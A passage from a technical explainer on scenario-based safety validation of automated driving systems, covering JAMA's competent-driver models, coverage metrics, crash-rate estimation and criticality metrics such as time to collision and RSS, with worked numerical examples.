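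Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and a car in the next lane at 64 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The other car cuts in at a sideways speed of 1.8 metres per second, the maximum that JAMA takes from its traffic data. The table shows what the simulated driver does from two starting gaps.

| Moment | Gap in case A | Gap in case B |
|---|---|---|
| The other car has drifted 0.375 m | 23 m | 15 m |
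| 0.4 s later, the driver recognises the danger | 19 m | 11 m |
| 0.75 s later, braking begins | 11.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.6 s later, braking reaches its limit | 6 m | Collision |
| The two cars reach the same speed | 2 m | – |
| **Result** | **Preventable** | **Unpreventable** |

In case A, the ego vehicle slows by 2.3 metres per second while the braking force builds up. It is then closing at 7.7 metres per second and needs another 7.7² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 metres, to match the other car's speed. An ADS that crashes here fails. In case B, the simulated driver hits the other car with a speed difference of about 33 km/h, so an ADS may also crash without failing, although JAMA's framework requires it to limit the harm. At the initial closing speed, the simulated driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash.

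In case B, a machine with the same brakes could avoid the collision that the simulated driver doesn't, if it began braking within about 0.55 seconds of the 0.375-metre drift. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that count as unpreventable by human standards, but the benchmark doesn't require them to.

At higher closing speeds, the two-second rule can even classify an avoidable collision as unpreventable. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 110 km/h when a car pulls out of a slow queue 60 metres ahead at 38 km/h. The gap is closing at 20 metres per second, so a collision is three seconds away. Read literally, the first model detects no danger until two seconds remain and the gap has shrunk to 40 metres. It then needs about 47 metres to avoid the collision, so it crashes, although the original 60 metres would have been enough.

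The regulation's second model describes a driver who anticipates. This driver compares the gap with the distance needed for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² after a 0.75-second delay. In this example, that distance is 20 × 0.75 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4), or 65 metres, so the driver reacts immediately. The driver's braking limit of 6 m/s² is gentler than the first model's, but braking at that limit takes only about 53 metres, which avoids the crash. Whether the ADS has to handle this cut-in therefore depends on which model of a competent driver the assessor chooses.

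Both models describe someone responding to danger created by others. When the ADS itself changes lanes or turns across traffic, JAMA applies a different test based on Japanese traffic law. The manoeuvre must not force another driver to brake or swerve suddenly.

### What the perception tests leave out

For each type of sensor, JAMA's engineers drew up a second kind of grid. The rows list possible causes of trouble, such as mud on the windscreen, low sun or the pattern on a pedestrian's clothes. The columns list the ways sensing or recognition can fail, such as overexposure or low contrast. The camera grid includes the shadows of guardrails and noise barriers, and the framework considers false detections as well as missed ones. This partly fills a gap in PEGASUS, whose conflict types did not cover an ADS that brakes for a shadow.

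If several causes lead to the same kind of failure, JAMA treats them as interchangeable. Engineers can test just one of them if the test is at least as severe as anything expected in the ODD. This greatly reduces the number of tests, and it makes sense for the sensor itself. Late-afternoon sun and oncoming headlights can both wash out part of an image, and an overexposed pixel is the same whichever one caused it.

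A trained network uses the rest of the image too. Its training data may include millions of headlights at night but very few vehicles against a low sun. If so, passing the headlight test is weak evidence that the network can handle the sun, even if the sun and the headlights overexpose the same number of pixels.

The camera grid does account for training, with a column headed "Not in learning data". But the argument for interchangeability doesn't hold for that column, because two objects missing from the training data may have nothing else in common. A network that copes with an unfamiliar trailer may still fail on an unfamiliar animal. The column's contents also depend on each developer's dataset, so a shared catalogue can't list them. JAMA's detailed camera scenarios cover blocked views, reduced contrast and overexposure.

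The same difficulty arises with combinations of disturbances. Engineers test two perception disturbances together only if physical reasoning suggests that one could make the other worse. Faded lane markings and an unusual paint scheme on a truck don't interact physically, so this rule gives no reason to test them together. But an end-to-end model processes both in the same image, and engineers can't rule out an interaction inside the network by studying the camera.

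A strength of the framework is that it judges perception disturbances by what the whole vehicle does. The ADS fails if it doesn't avoid the collision despite the glare or rain, whether the cause lies in the sensor, the network or the brakes. The weakness is in choosing the tests, since a failure that depends on what the network learned will show up only if one of the chosen scenarios triggers it.

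The scenario-based analysis in ISO 34502 considers general physical constraints, such as a sensor's field of view, but the failings of a particular machine-learning algorithm "are neglected". Engineers examine those failings in a separate analysis that starts from the system itself, under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and may turn the findings into extra test scenarios. They can begin with the known weaknesses of each part if the system is modular, but with an end-to-end model they first have to find out what the network responds to.

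## What does it mean to cover a scenario space?

Coverage is a measure of how much of a defined scenario space the tests have exercised. Developers usually give it as a percentage: the number of items tested, divided by the number of items on some list. A claim of 95% coverage therefore means little without the list, and developers could be counting at least four different things:

- **Categories.** The catalogue contains every type of situation, such as a cut-in or a left turn across traffic.
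- **Parameter ranges.** Within one category, the tests reach all the speeds, gaps and other values in the logical scenario.
- **The ODD.** The tests include all the roads, weather and light in which the system may drive.
- **Behaviours.** The tests make the system do everything it is able to do, such as braking, swerving and giving way.

A test programme can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. Ten thousand cut-ins might include every combination of speed and gap but all take place in daylight on straight roads, with the ego vehicle braking gently each time.

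In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp of the Dutch institute TNO say that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. They take both requirements from earlier work on testing robots. Miles driven don't qualify, because there is no total to divide them by. A count of concrete scenarios doesn't qualify either, because the number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite.

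### Bins and combinations

One way to calculate coverage as a percentage is to treat a logical scenario as a space with a volume. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, a 2022 paper, multiplies the widths of the parameter ranges to get the total volume, then calculates the share that engineers have verified. With many parameters, this share can be low even when engineers have verified much of each range. If they have verified half the range of each parameter, they have covered 50% of a one-parameter space but only 1/256, or 0.4%, of an eight-parameter space.

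A single test run is a point with no volume, so engineers usually divide each parameter's range into bins. They count a combination of bins as covered once they have run one scenario in it. For the earlier motorway cut-in, which has eight parameters, ten bins per parameter give 10⁸, or 100 million, concrete scenarios. Running them all at one second each would take about 3.2 years.

A thousand simulators working in parallel would finish in about 28 hours, so the task is feasible for a single category. But adding three more parameters, such as the rain, the height of the sun and the other car's colour, would multiply the number of simulations by a thousand, and the work would again take about three years.

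Bins can also hide differences. If a gap range of 10 to 80 metres is split into ten bins, each is 7 metres wide. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the cars in the first bin might be anywhere from 2 to 3.4 seconds from a collision, yet one run counts as covering the whole bin. Neurohr and colleagues warn that any such division may leave safety violations undiscovered between the tested points. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) describes a test framework that uses low-dispersion sequences for continuous parameters. These spread out the test points to keep the largest untested region small.

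Engineers can avoid most of the runs if they don't require every full combination of parameter values. Under *t*-way coverage, every combination of values for any *t* parameters must appear in at least one run. The case *t* = 2 is called pairwise coverage. *ComOpT* (2021), which presents a tool for generating such tests, gives an example in which the first scenario has sun, a straight road and a car driving straight on. A good second scenario has rain, a T-junction and a U-turn, because it adds three new pairs: rain with the junction, rain with the U-turn, and the junction with the U-turn.

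The cut-in has 28 pairs of parameters, each with 100 pairs of values, which makes 2,800 pairs to cover. At least 100 runs are necessary, because two parameters alone have 100 pairs. A simple construction does it in 121:

1. Number the parameters 0 to 7 and give each one 11 values, numbered 0 to 10.
2. For every choice of two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 10, create one run. In it, parameter *i* takes the value *a* + *ib*, or the remainder after dividing by 11 if that is larger than 10.
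3. Any two parameters now show each pair of values in exactly one of the 121 runs, because the two values determine *a* and *b*.
4. Replace the eleventh value with any of the other ten. All pairs of the ten remaining values are still there.

The same method with longer formulas covers larger combinations in at most 11ᵗ runs.

| Every combination of | Combinations to cover | Runs needed | Time at one run per second |
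|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter | 80 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 2 parameters | 2,800 | 100–121 | About 2 minutes |
| 3 parameters | 56,000 | 1,000–1,331 | Up to 22 minutes |
| 4 parameters | 700,000 | 10,000–14,641 | Up to 4 hours |
| All 8 parameters | 100 million | 100 million | 3.2 years |

These figures hold only if values can be combined freely. Some combinations make no sense, such as a cut-in by a slower car that is travelling faster than the ego vehicle, and ComOpT lets engineers exclude them.

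Pairwise coverage isn't guaranteed to find a failure that needs three particular values together. This is a serious limitation even for this simple cut-in, because the braking the ego vehicle needs depends on its own speed, the other car's speed and the gap. Those three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 runs can cover at most 121 of them. The tests may never combine the fastest ego vehicle with the slowest car and the shortest gap, even though they include each pair of those values. If the car behind also limits how hard the ego vehicle can brake, the failure depends on four parameters.

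Testers of ordinary software accept this risk because most bugs are simpler. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. This would be expected in code where each condition checks only a few variables. A neural network mixes many inputs, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for an end-to-end model.

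The order of events can matter as much as the combination. A car that brakes and then changes lanes poses a different problem from one that changes lanes and then brakes. Jin and Rajan (2026), in *Maneuver Sequence Coverage of Scenarios for Autonomous Driving System*, compared coverage measures on a large scenario dataset. Coverage of four-manoeuvre sequences detected all the violations and threats in the dataset, while four-way combinations that ignored order detected 35% and ComOpT's measure detected about 30%.

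### Sorting recorded traffic

Bins and combinations cover the parameters of a scenario that engineers have already written. Other measures start from recorded traffic and sort it into types. TNO's tag-based measure pairs each scenario category with each tag, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left", and requires *n* examples of every pairing. If *N* is the number of examples found for a pairing, then:

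coverage = sum of min(*n*, *N*) over all pairings ÷ (*n* × number of pairings)

The count for each pairing of a scenario category with a tag is capped at *n*, so a million examples of ordinary car-following cannot make up for a missing cut-in. On the highD motorway recordings, de Gelder and colleagues used 10 categories and 18 tags and found at least ten examples of all 180 pairings, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. Coverage was lower for *n* = 100. For example, they found only 17 cases of the ego vehicle merging into an occupied lane with another vehicle alongside on its left, which count as 0.17 of a full pairing. None of the tags concerned weather or light, so the 100% score applied only to the types, positions and movements of vehicles.

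The researchers also found that at least one of their ten categories applied at about 75% of the recorded moments. They point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise this to 100%. The two categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also reach 100% without describing anything useful.

Tree-based classification makes the list of scenario types systematic. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines each feature of a drive as a logical formula that software can check. For example, the ego vehicle counts as being in a junction if its road is a junction in at least 80% of the snapshots. With *n* independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible classes. Turning left, oncoming traffic and a crossing pedestrian would give eight classes, so a single recorded drive would cover 12.5%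 of them. Arranging the features in a tree removes many impossible classes, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

The team tried this on 100 five-minute runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, treating each simulated vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. This produced 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments. Coverage of the road features reached 100% after about 12,000 segments. Coverage reached only 48% with moving road users included, and 26% with weather and time of day as well, which left 3,702 classes unseen. More driving of the same kind would have raised coverage only slowly, because the 15 most common of the 175 classes seen at the 48% stage accounted for three-quarters of the segments.

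A graph can describe how road users relate to one another without a separate feature for each arrangement. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's framework, each road user is a node, and edges show who is leading, following, beside or facing whom. The researchers drew 18 small graphs of typical situations, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection, and used software to search for them in the graphs of whole scenes. They compared 2,050 scenes from CARLA with 17,000 from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset that self-driving test cars recorded in six American cities.

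The 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes across both datasets, so many road users fitted none of them. Some patterns also differed in frequency between the datasets. A cut-out at an intersection, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. There were also gaps within patterns that both datasets contained. In one pattern with a vehicle ahead and another in a neighbouring lane, CARLA had too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12–15 metres per second.

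Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a point, so that similar scenes lie close together. Engineers can then look for regions with many real scenes and no simulated ones, even if nobody has named the situation. However, similarity depends on what the graph contains. The network received the type and speed of each road user, whether it was at an intersection or had changed lanes, and its relations to other road users, but no information about light, weather or appearance.

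Semantic scene coverage (S3C) builds similar graphs from sensor data. Software identifies the objects in a camera image and the spatial relations between them, such as "a car is near, ahead and in the same lane". Images with the same graph belong to the same class, and engineers can check which classes in a test specification appear in their dataset. These graphs are closer to what an end-to-end model receives than a table of speeds and gaps is. A graph is useful because it leaves out most of the image, but an end-to-end model may respond to something omitted.

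All these methods need labels, which are expensive at the scale of a fleet. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, worked with 90,000 short scenes from the test fleet of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and 68 types of conflict from a large American study of human driving. They trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, on 8,000 scenes with labels from a mostly automated tool. It then labelled 80,000 more, from which a much smaller model, SCOUT, learned to predict the labels. Instead of the video, SCOUT uses data that the car's perception software has already computed. It takes 7.3 seconds per scene against 69.4 for the larger model, and is nearly as accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.80 against 0.84. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of conflicts found; a perfect score is 1.)

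These scores measure how accurately SCOUT labels conflicts, not safety, but labelling errors can distort estimates of coverage. On average across groups of conflict types, about 18% of SCOUT's detections were false, and for a rare type a few false detections could make an empty cell look covered. A driving system that measures its own coverage this way could also miss conflicts. If its perception software fails to register a cyclist, the data it passes to SCOUT may contain no sign of the conflict.

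Few measures deal with what the vehicle itself does. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) comes close by combining sensor readings with the area the vehicle can physically reach. A parked truck 40 metres ahead matters to a car travelling at 60 miles per hour but not to one travelling at 5. The measure therefore treats the same surroundings as different tests when the vehicle's speed changes what it can hit.

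### From coverage to a crash rate

A crash rate needs information that none of these percentages contains. Safety engineers distinguish the risk in a single scenario, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls microscopic, from the average risk to society, which it calls macroscopic. To get from one to the other, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, multiply each scenario's exposure by the probability and the severity of a crash, and add up the results for the whole ODD. Leaving severity aside, this becomes:

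crash rate = *e*₁*p*₁ + *e*₂*p*₂ + … + *e*ₖ*p*ₖ + *r*

Here *e*ᵢ is the exposure to category *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the system crashes when it meets that category, and *r* is the rate of crashes in situations that the catalogue doesn't list. Each *p*ᵢ is an average over concrete scenarios, weighted by how often each one occurs. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses both weights as inputs to its evaluation. The table shows a made-up example.

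| Category | Encounters per million miles | Probability of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 |
| Construction closure | 50 | 1 in 250 | 0.2 |
| Not listed | Unknown | Unknown | *r* |

A developer who runs one test in each listed category has covered 100% of the categories, and that figure would be the same if every crash probability were ten times higher. Construction closures make up 0.4% of encounters in the listed categories but 40% of the crashes. If the car also meets an unlisted situation once per million miles and crashes half the time, the expected total doubles from 0.5 to 1 crash per million miles.

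To conclude from successful tests that the crash rate is low, a developer has to assume four things:

1. The categories are exhaustive, so that *r* is negligible.
2. The exposures are known.
3. The tested points represent their untested neighbours.
4. The test reproduces whatever matters in reality.

As with JAMA's pedestrian scenarios, broad categories make a list easier to complete, but each test must then represent very different situations. Estimating what the catalogue misses requires evidence from outside it, such as fleet logs. Even a list that covers the whole ODD may not be enough, because a vehicle can meet conditions it wasn't designed for. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how well an ODD matches the vehicle's actual operating conditions.

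To estimate exposure, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) searches recorded drives for the tags that define a scenario category and counts the encounters per hour. But PEGASUS found that exposure depends partly on the ADS, so counts from human driving can be misleading. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes an earlier risk estimate on this point, since its exposures came from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route.

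Running more tests doesn't make them more realistic. If a simulator gives wet roads too much grip, every wet-road run will have the same error. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want a safety case to document the validation of each tool used to produce the results, from the scenario database to the sensor models.

### Do neighbouring scenarios behave alike?

The assumption about neighbours is easy to defend for a simple braking controller. Suppose the controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay. When its car is closing on another at *v* metres per second, it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to match the other car's speed. At 10 metres per second that is 13.3 metres, so a 20-metre gap leaves 6.7 metres to spare.

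Between 10 and 12.5 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds at most 0.5 + 12.5/6, or about 2.6 metres, to the distance needed. An increase of 2.5 metres per second therefore uses up at most 6.5 of the 6.7 metres. Lower speeds need less distance, so a single pass at 10 metres per second covers every speed up to 12.5. This inference depends on knowing from the physics that the distance needed grows with speed, and how fast it can grow.

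Real planning software may switch suddenly from braking to changing lanes, so two nearly identical scenarios on either side of the switch can end differently. But if engineers wrote the rule for switching, they can find the threshold in the code and test both sides.

For an end-to-end model, engineers have neither the equation nor the threshold. It is reasonable to expect the model to behave smoothly in ordinary daylight cut-ins, since its training data probably contained many of them, but engineers need separate evidence for this, for example from experiments that change one detail of a scene at a time. They also have to decide what "close" means. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) assumes that the difference between two sufficiently close points can be ignored, in a space whose dimensions describe only how the surrounding vehicles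 behave. Those dimensions leave out everything else that affects the camera image, such as the position of the sun.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem. If engineers draw cut-ins at random from the real distribution, the share that end in a crash is a fair estimate of *p*, however irregular the model's behaviour. By the rule of three, 150,000 runs without a crash would show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 50,000. But the sample has to be realistic in everything that affects the model, including the light, the paint and the dirt on the lens. If engineers vary only the cut-in's eight parameters and leave everything else at the simulator's defaults, the estimate applies only under those defaults.

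### Using coverage to find gaps

The best argument for measuring coverage is that it shows which scenarios haven't been tested. A high percentage is evidence of safety only if all four assumptions hold. Even if they don't, an empty cell for cut-outs at intersections shows that the developer has no test results for them, whether the system is a modular stack or an end-to-end model.

Testers can also use an empty cell to decide what to do next. De Gelder and colleagues list the options: collect more data, send cars to look for the missing conditions, or add categories. Testers who don't know which cells are empty may keep collecting the kinds of data they already have. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts adequately. Adding traffic does not necessarily make a test more dangerous either, because vehicles slow down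 when the road is crowded.

The list of gaps has to be short enough for a person to read. Schallau and colleagues considered their 3,702 missing classes too many to analyse in detail, so they looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, including overtaking with a red light and a stop sign with heavy traffic. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads, which explains many of the missing classes and gives engineers a specific problem to fix in the simulated traffic.

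Some evidence suggests that test suites with better coverage find more failures. In a study of two autonomous vehicles in two simulators, PhysCov's scores correlated strongly with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports that its measures of diversity and coverage correlate strongly with the number of bugs detected in simulation tests. Neither result gives the number of failures that the tests missed.

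Explicit lists also help outsiders check a manufacturer's tests. Op den Camp and de Gelder want manufacturers to show how they compiled their tests and how well these cover the ODD, so that an authority can ask why a category is missing. They also describe SYNERGIES, a European project that is linking scenario databases from different organisations and developing measures of their joint coverage. Scenarios recorded elsewhere could then fill some of the gaps in a Dutch motorway database.

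Aiming for a high coverage percentage can mislead testers, however. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compared simulated pedestrians that crossed the road in front of an automated car. Some moved at random and others chose when to cross. The tests were meant to produce conflicts that the car could still avoid, and each test ended as soon as a pedestrian created one. When there were few pedestrians, the more capable ones produced more of these conflicts but scored lower on coverage of situations because their tests ended sooner.

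## How are critical scenarios selected, and what do the metrics miss?

Many of the 100 million combinations in the eight-parameter cut-in are uneventful. The other car moves over with plenty of room, the ADS slows slightly, and the engineers learn very little. They would rather test combinations that come close to a crash. To find these, they usually calculate criticality metrics for recorded or simulated situations and keep those whose values cross a threshold.

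*Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (Wagener, Weißensteiner et al., 2020) describes a simple filtering procedure from a European project with 17 partners. Engineers search a scenario database for logical scenarios that match the system's ODD, the events it must respond to and the manoeuvres it can perform. They add important scenarios that recordings are unlikely to contain, such as a pedestrian on a motorway. Then they choose parameter values from the recorded distributions, assuming that values near the edges matter most.

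In their 2020 paper on scenario-based testing, Neurohr and colleagues compare two ways of choosing those values. Engineers can sample them as often as they occur in real traffic, but then rare, dangerous combinations may never come up. They can instead favour critical combinations, but then the metric has to reflect real danger, its threshold has to separate dangerous scenarios from harmless ones, and the search has to reach every critical region of the parameter space. In the cut-in, one such region might contain very short gaps and another might contain longer gaps followed by hard braking, so a search that settles in the first could miss the second.

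### Measuring a closing gap

Traffic engineers developed the best-known metrics to study human drivers. Crashes at any one junction are rare, so counting close calls gives results sooner. It also costs less, according to *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025). *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) credits General Motors with popularising the idea in 1968.

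Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres behind another car. In the first case below, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. In the second, both cars travel at the same speed. In the formulas, *d* is the gap, *v*₁ is the ego vehicle's speed and *v*₂ is the speed of the car ahead.

| Metric | Formula | Ego vehicle at 90 km/h, car ahead at 54 km/h | Both at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | *d* ÷ (*v*₁ − *v*₂) | 2 s | Infinite |
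| Time headway | *d* ÷ *v*₁ | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Required deceleration | (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² ÷ 2*d* | 2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| RSS safe distance | *v*₁*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B* | 83 m | 58 m |

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before the ego vehicle and another car collide if neither changes speed. Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the other car's current position, and several countries use it in driving recommendations and in setting fines. The required deceleration is the constant braking that would slow the ego vehicle to the other car's speed just before contact.

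The last row comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It gives the gap the ego vehicle needs to avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, and the ego vehicle accelerates at *a* during a response time *ρ* before braking at only *b*. Negative results count as zero. The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for *ρ* and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for *a*, *b* and *B*. RSS classifies a situation as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too short.

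A fifth metric, post-encroachment time, applies to road users whose paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the next one entering it. If a cyclist clears the area at 4.0 seconds and a car enters it at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Engineers can calculate it only after the encounter.

The metrics give very different results for the second case in the table. TTC assumes that both cars carry on as they are, and since the gap isn't closing, it is infinite and no braking is necessary. But RSS also accounts for what the other car could do, and the ego vehicle is well inside the RSS distance because it might hit the other car if that car braked hard.

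Each of these values describes a single moment. In the first case, if the ego vehicle does nothing for a second, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s². Half a second later it doubles again. Engineers can account for the road by dividing the required deceleration by the deceleration available, which gives a ratio called the brake threat number. The original 2.5 m/s² is a third of what JAMA's competent driver can achieve on a dry road, but 85% of what the grip on JAMA's wet road allows.

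### Why the metrics disagree

For a car closing on another at constant speed, the required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so the two metrics can rank the same situations differently. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), which presents a method for predicting crashes, gives common thresholds of 1.5 seconds for TTC and 3.5 m/s² for required deceleration. The 20-metre case above isn't critical by either threshold. A 7-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second is critical by TTC (1.4 seconds) but needs only 1.8 m/s² of braking. A 40-metre gap closing at 20 metres per second isn't critical by TTC (2 seconds) but is critical by required deceleration (5 m/s²).

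Teams that use different time-to-collision (TTC) thresholds may select different scenarios. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives typical thresholds of one to three seconds and shows how to fit a threshold to human judgments of which scenarios are critical. In one set of samples from a single logical scenario, the best TTC threshold was just 0.24 seconds. It identified 71% of the critical scenarios and correctly excluded 94% of the others.

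Those percentages would be worse in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 recorded scenarios were critical, the same threshold would select 71 of them, miss 29 and also select 594 harmless ones. For choosing tests, the 29 missed scenarios are a larger problem than the false alarms, which only take up simulation time.

Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, measured how often metrics disagree. For the US road-safety agency NHTSA, they applied 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, with 51 variants, to the same recordings of one car following another. One dataset contained normal highway driving and the other collisions and near misses. Because some metrics produce a time and others a distance or a yes-or-no answer, the researchers converted every result into a classification before comparing them. On a scale from 0 (complete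 disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), pairs of metrics averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The metrics disagreed this much even for car-following on a straight road, which is about the simplest driving situation and one that many of them were designed for.

The choice of prediction model matters more in crossing traffic. Suppose a car will reach a crossing point in 3.0 seconds and a cyclist in 3.4. A model that treats each as a moving point predicts no contact, so TTC is infinite, although the two will pass dangerously close. Giving them realistic sizes helps, but Westhofen and colleagues point out that a small change in one vehicle's heading can still remove the predicted collision and raise a related metric, time to brake, from a low value to infinity. The real danger has hardly changed, but a search algorithm guided by the metric would treat the new scene as safe.

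A more cautious metric, worst time to collision, covers every movement the two road users could make. It misses fewer critical encounters but also selects many harmless ones. Predictive encroachment time is the difference between the two predicted arrival times, which is 0.4 seconds here. However, it would be zero for two cars that are both 20 seconds from a junction, even though they have plenty of time to adjust. A later version also accounts for how far away the encounter is.

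Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing metrics for a particular task. For example, they looked for metrics that could identify critical left turns across oncoming traffic. They started with 43 and removed those designed for other road users or for car-following, those that need a predicted collision, and those with other weaknesses. This left 14 metrics and excluded TTC, time headway and RSS. The researchers relied mostly on their own judgment because they found no published evidence for many of the metrics' properties.

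### Looking for causes

Small gaps and hard braking appear shortly before a crash. To find what causes them, engineers in the VVM project developed a method that Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues proposed in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The method is meant to reduce the endless variety of traffic to a manageable set of dangers and explanations. The paper defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. It calls any factor associated with higher criticality, such as an obstructed view or a slippery road, a "criticality phenomenon".

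Engineers first identify a phenomenon and check whether it is associated with higher values of a suitable metric. They then model how it arises and how it increases the danger. For a slippery road, the model links the weather and road surface to tyre grip, and tyre grip to the braking and steering that the car needs and has available. Engineers can use the model to look for ways to prevent the danger or reduce its effect.

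The 2023 report by Neurohr and colleagues describes how Babisch and colleagues searched for these phenomena in GIDAS, a German database of reconstructed accidents. They started with 166 candidates and found 116 of them among 15,417 urban accidents involving cars. Most often, five or six phenomena were present in the same accident. About 23% of the accidents involved an obstructed view. Dark clothing on a pedestrian or cyclist was among the 20 phenomena with the highest associated risk, but TTC does not account for clothing.

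This is an advantage over selecting scenarios by metrics alone. But the accident risks in the study are for human drivers, and the project treated phenomena that affect machine perception as a separate group. The check for higher criticality also relies on the metrics. If a pattern on a van causes errors in only one neural network, it will not be associated with higher accident risk or criticality in human traffic, and the engineers will drop it unless an expert considers it relevant.

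### Do near misses predict crashes?

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes the usual hierarchy of severity. Interactions are ordinary encounters, conflicts are interactions that approach a collision, and near misses are conflicts severe enough to warrant a safety review. Far fewer datasets are precise enough to identify near misses than to identify interactions.

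*HERMES* (2026) explains that researchers who use near misses as a substitute for crashes assume that both have similar causes. But according to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), the correlation between near-miss and crash counts varies with the setting, threshold and study design. Many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about how much crash risk values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds indicate. The paper concludes that the metrics are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. One reason, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), is that the usual metrics derive risk from assumptions about motion and have not been calibrated against actual collisions.

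Statisticians have tried to bridge this gap with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the most severe near misses to crashes. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 events with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds and 100 with a minimum below 1 second. If the count keeps falling tenfold with every half-second, there will be 10 events below 0.5 seconds and one at zero, which is a crash. But drivers may react more strongly as the danger grows. The same records also fit a count that falls a hundredfold with every further half-second, which would make the expected number of crashes 0.01.

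A ranking may be enough for selecting tests, since engineers only need to know which scenarios to run first. Estimating a crash rate from near misses requires much more than a ranking, and it assumes that the same process produces both near misses and crashes. With a human driver, braking slightly later can turn a near miss into a crash. But an end-to-end model that doesn't respond to white trailers at all may crash into them while having few near misses to warn the developer.

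### Failures that don't look critical

The formulas use positions, speeds, times and assumed accelerations, but not appearance. A dark car in good light and a white trailer against a bright sky have the same time to collision (TTC) if they cut in at the same speed and distance, so engineers who rank scenarios by TTC have no reason to test both. A more thorough search for low-TTC scenarios doesn't help because, as Neurohr and colleagues noted in 2020, optimising a metric can reveal only dangers that the scenario's parameters influence and the simulator reproduces.

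The metrics can also miss what PEGASUS called automation risks, such as braking for a shadow. If an ADS travelling at 108 km/h on an empty motorway brakes this way at 6 m/s², TTC stays infinite. If another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed and doesn't react, after one second the gap is 17 metres and closing at 6 m/s, so TTC is 2.8 seconds. Engineers can detect the second case if they calculate TTC for every pair of vehicles, not only for the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead. On the empty road, the same fault doesn't change TTC, although it could cause a crash the next time a truck is following.

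Metrics calculated in the car share a weakness with SCOUT: they indicate a calm scene if the car's perception software misses a cyclist. To save storage, fleets can keep sensor data only when a metric crosses a threshold, which Westhofen and colleagues describe as a common use of such metrics. If the missed cyclist was the only danger, the data isn't kept, and engineers can't reanalyze it later with better software.

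A scene can also be easy for a person and hard for a network. A human driver barely notices a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a bus, but a model might brake for it. A threshold fitted to human judgments would give this scene the lowest priority. Conversely, metrics based on human braking can select scenarios that are hard for people but manageable for an automated car. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the car may still be able to avoid a collision by steering at the last second, which human drivers often don't attempt.

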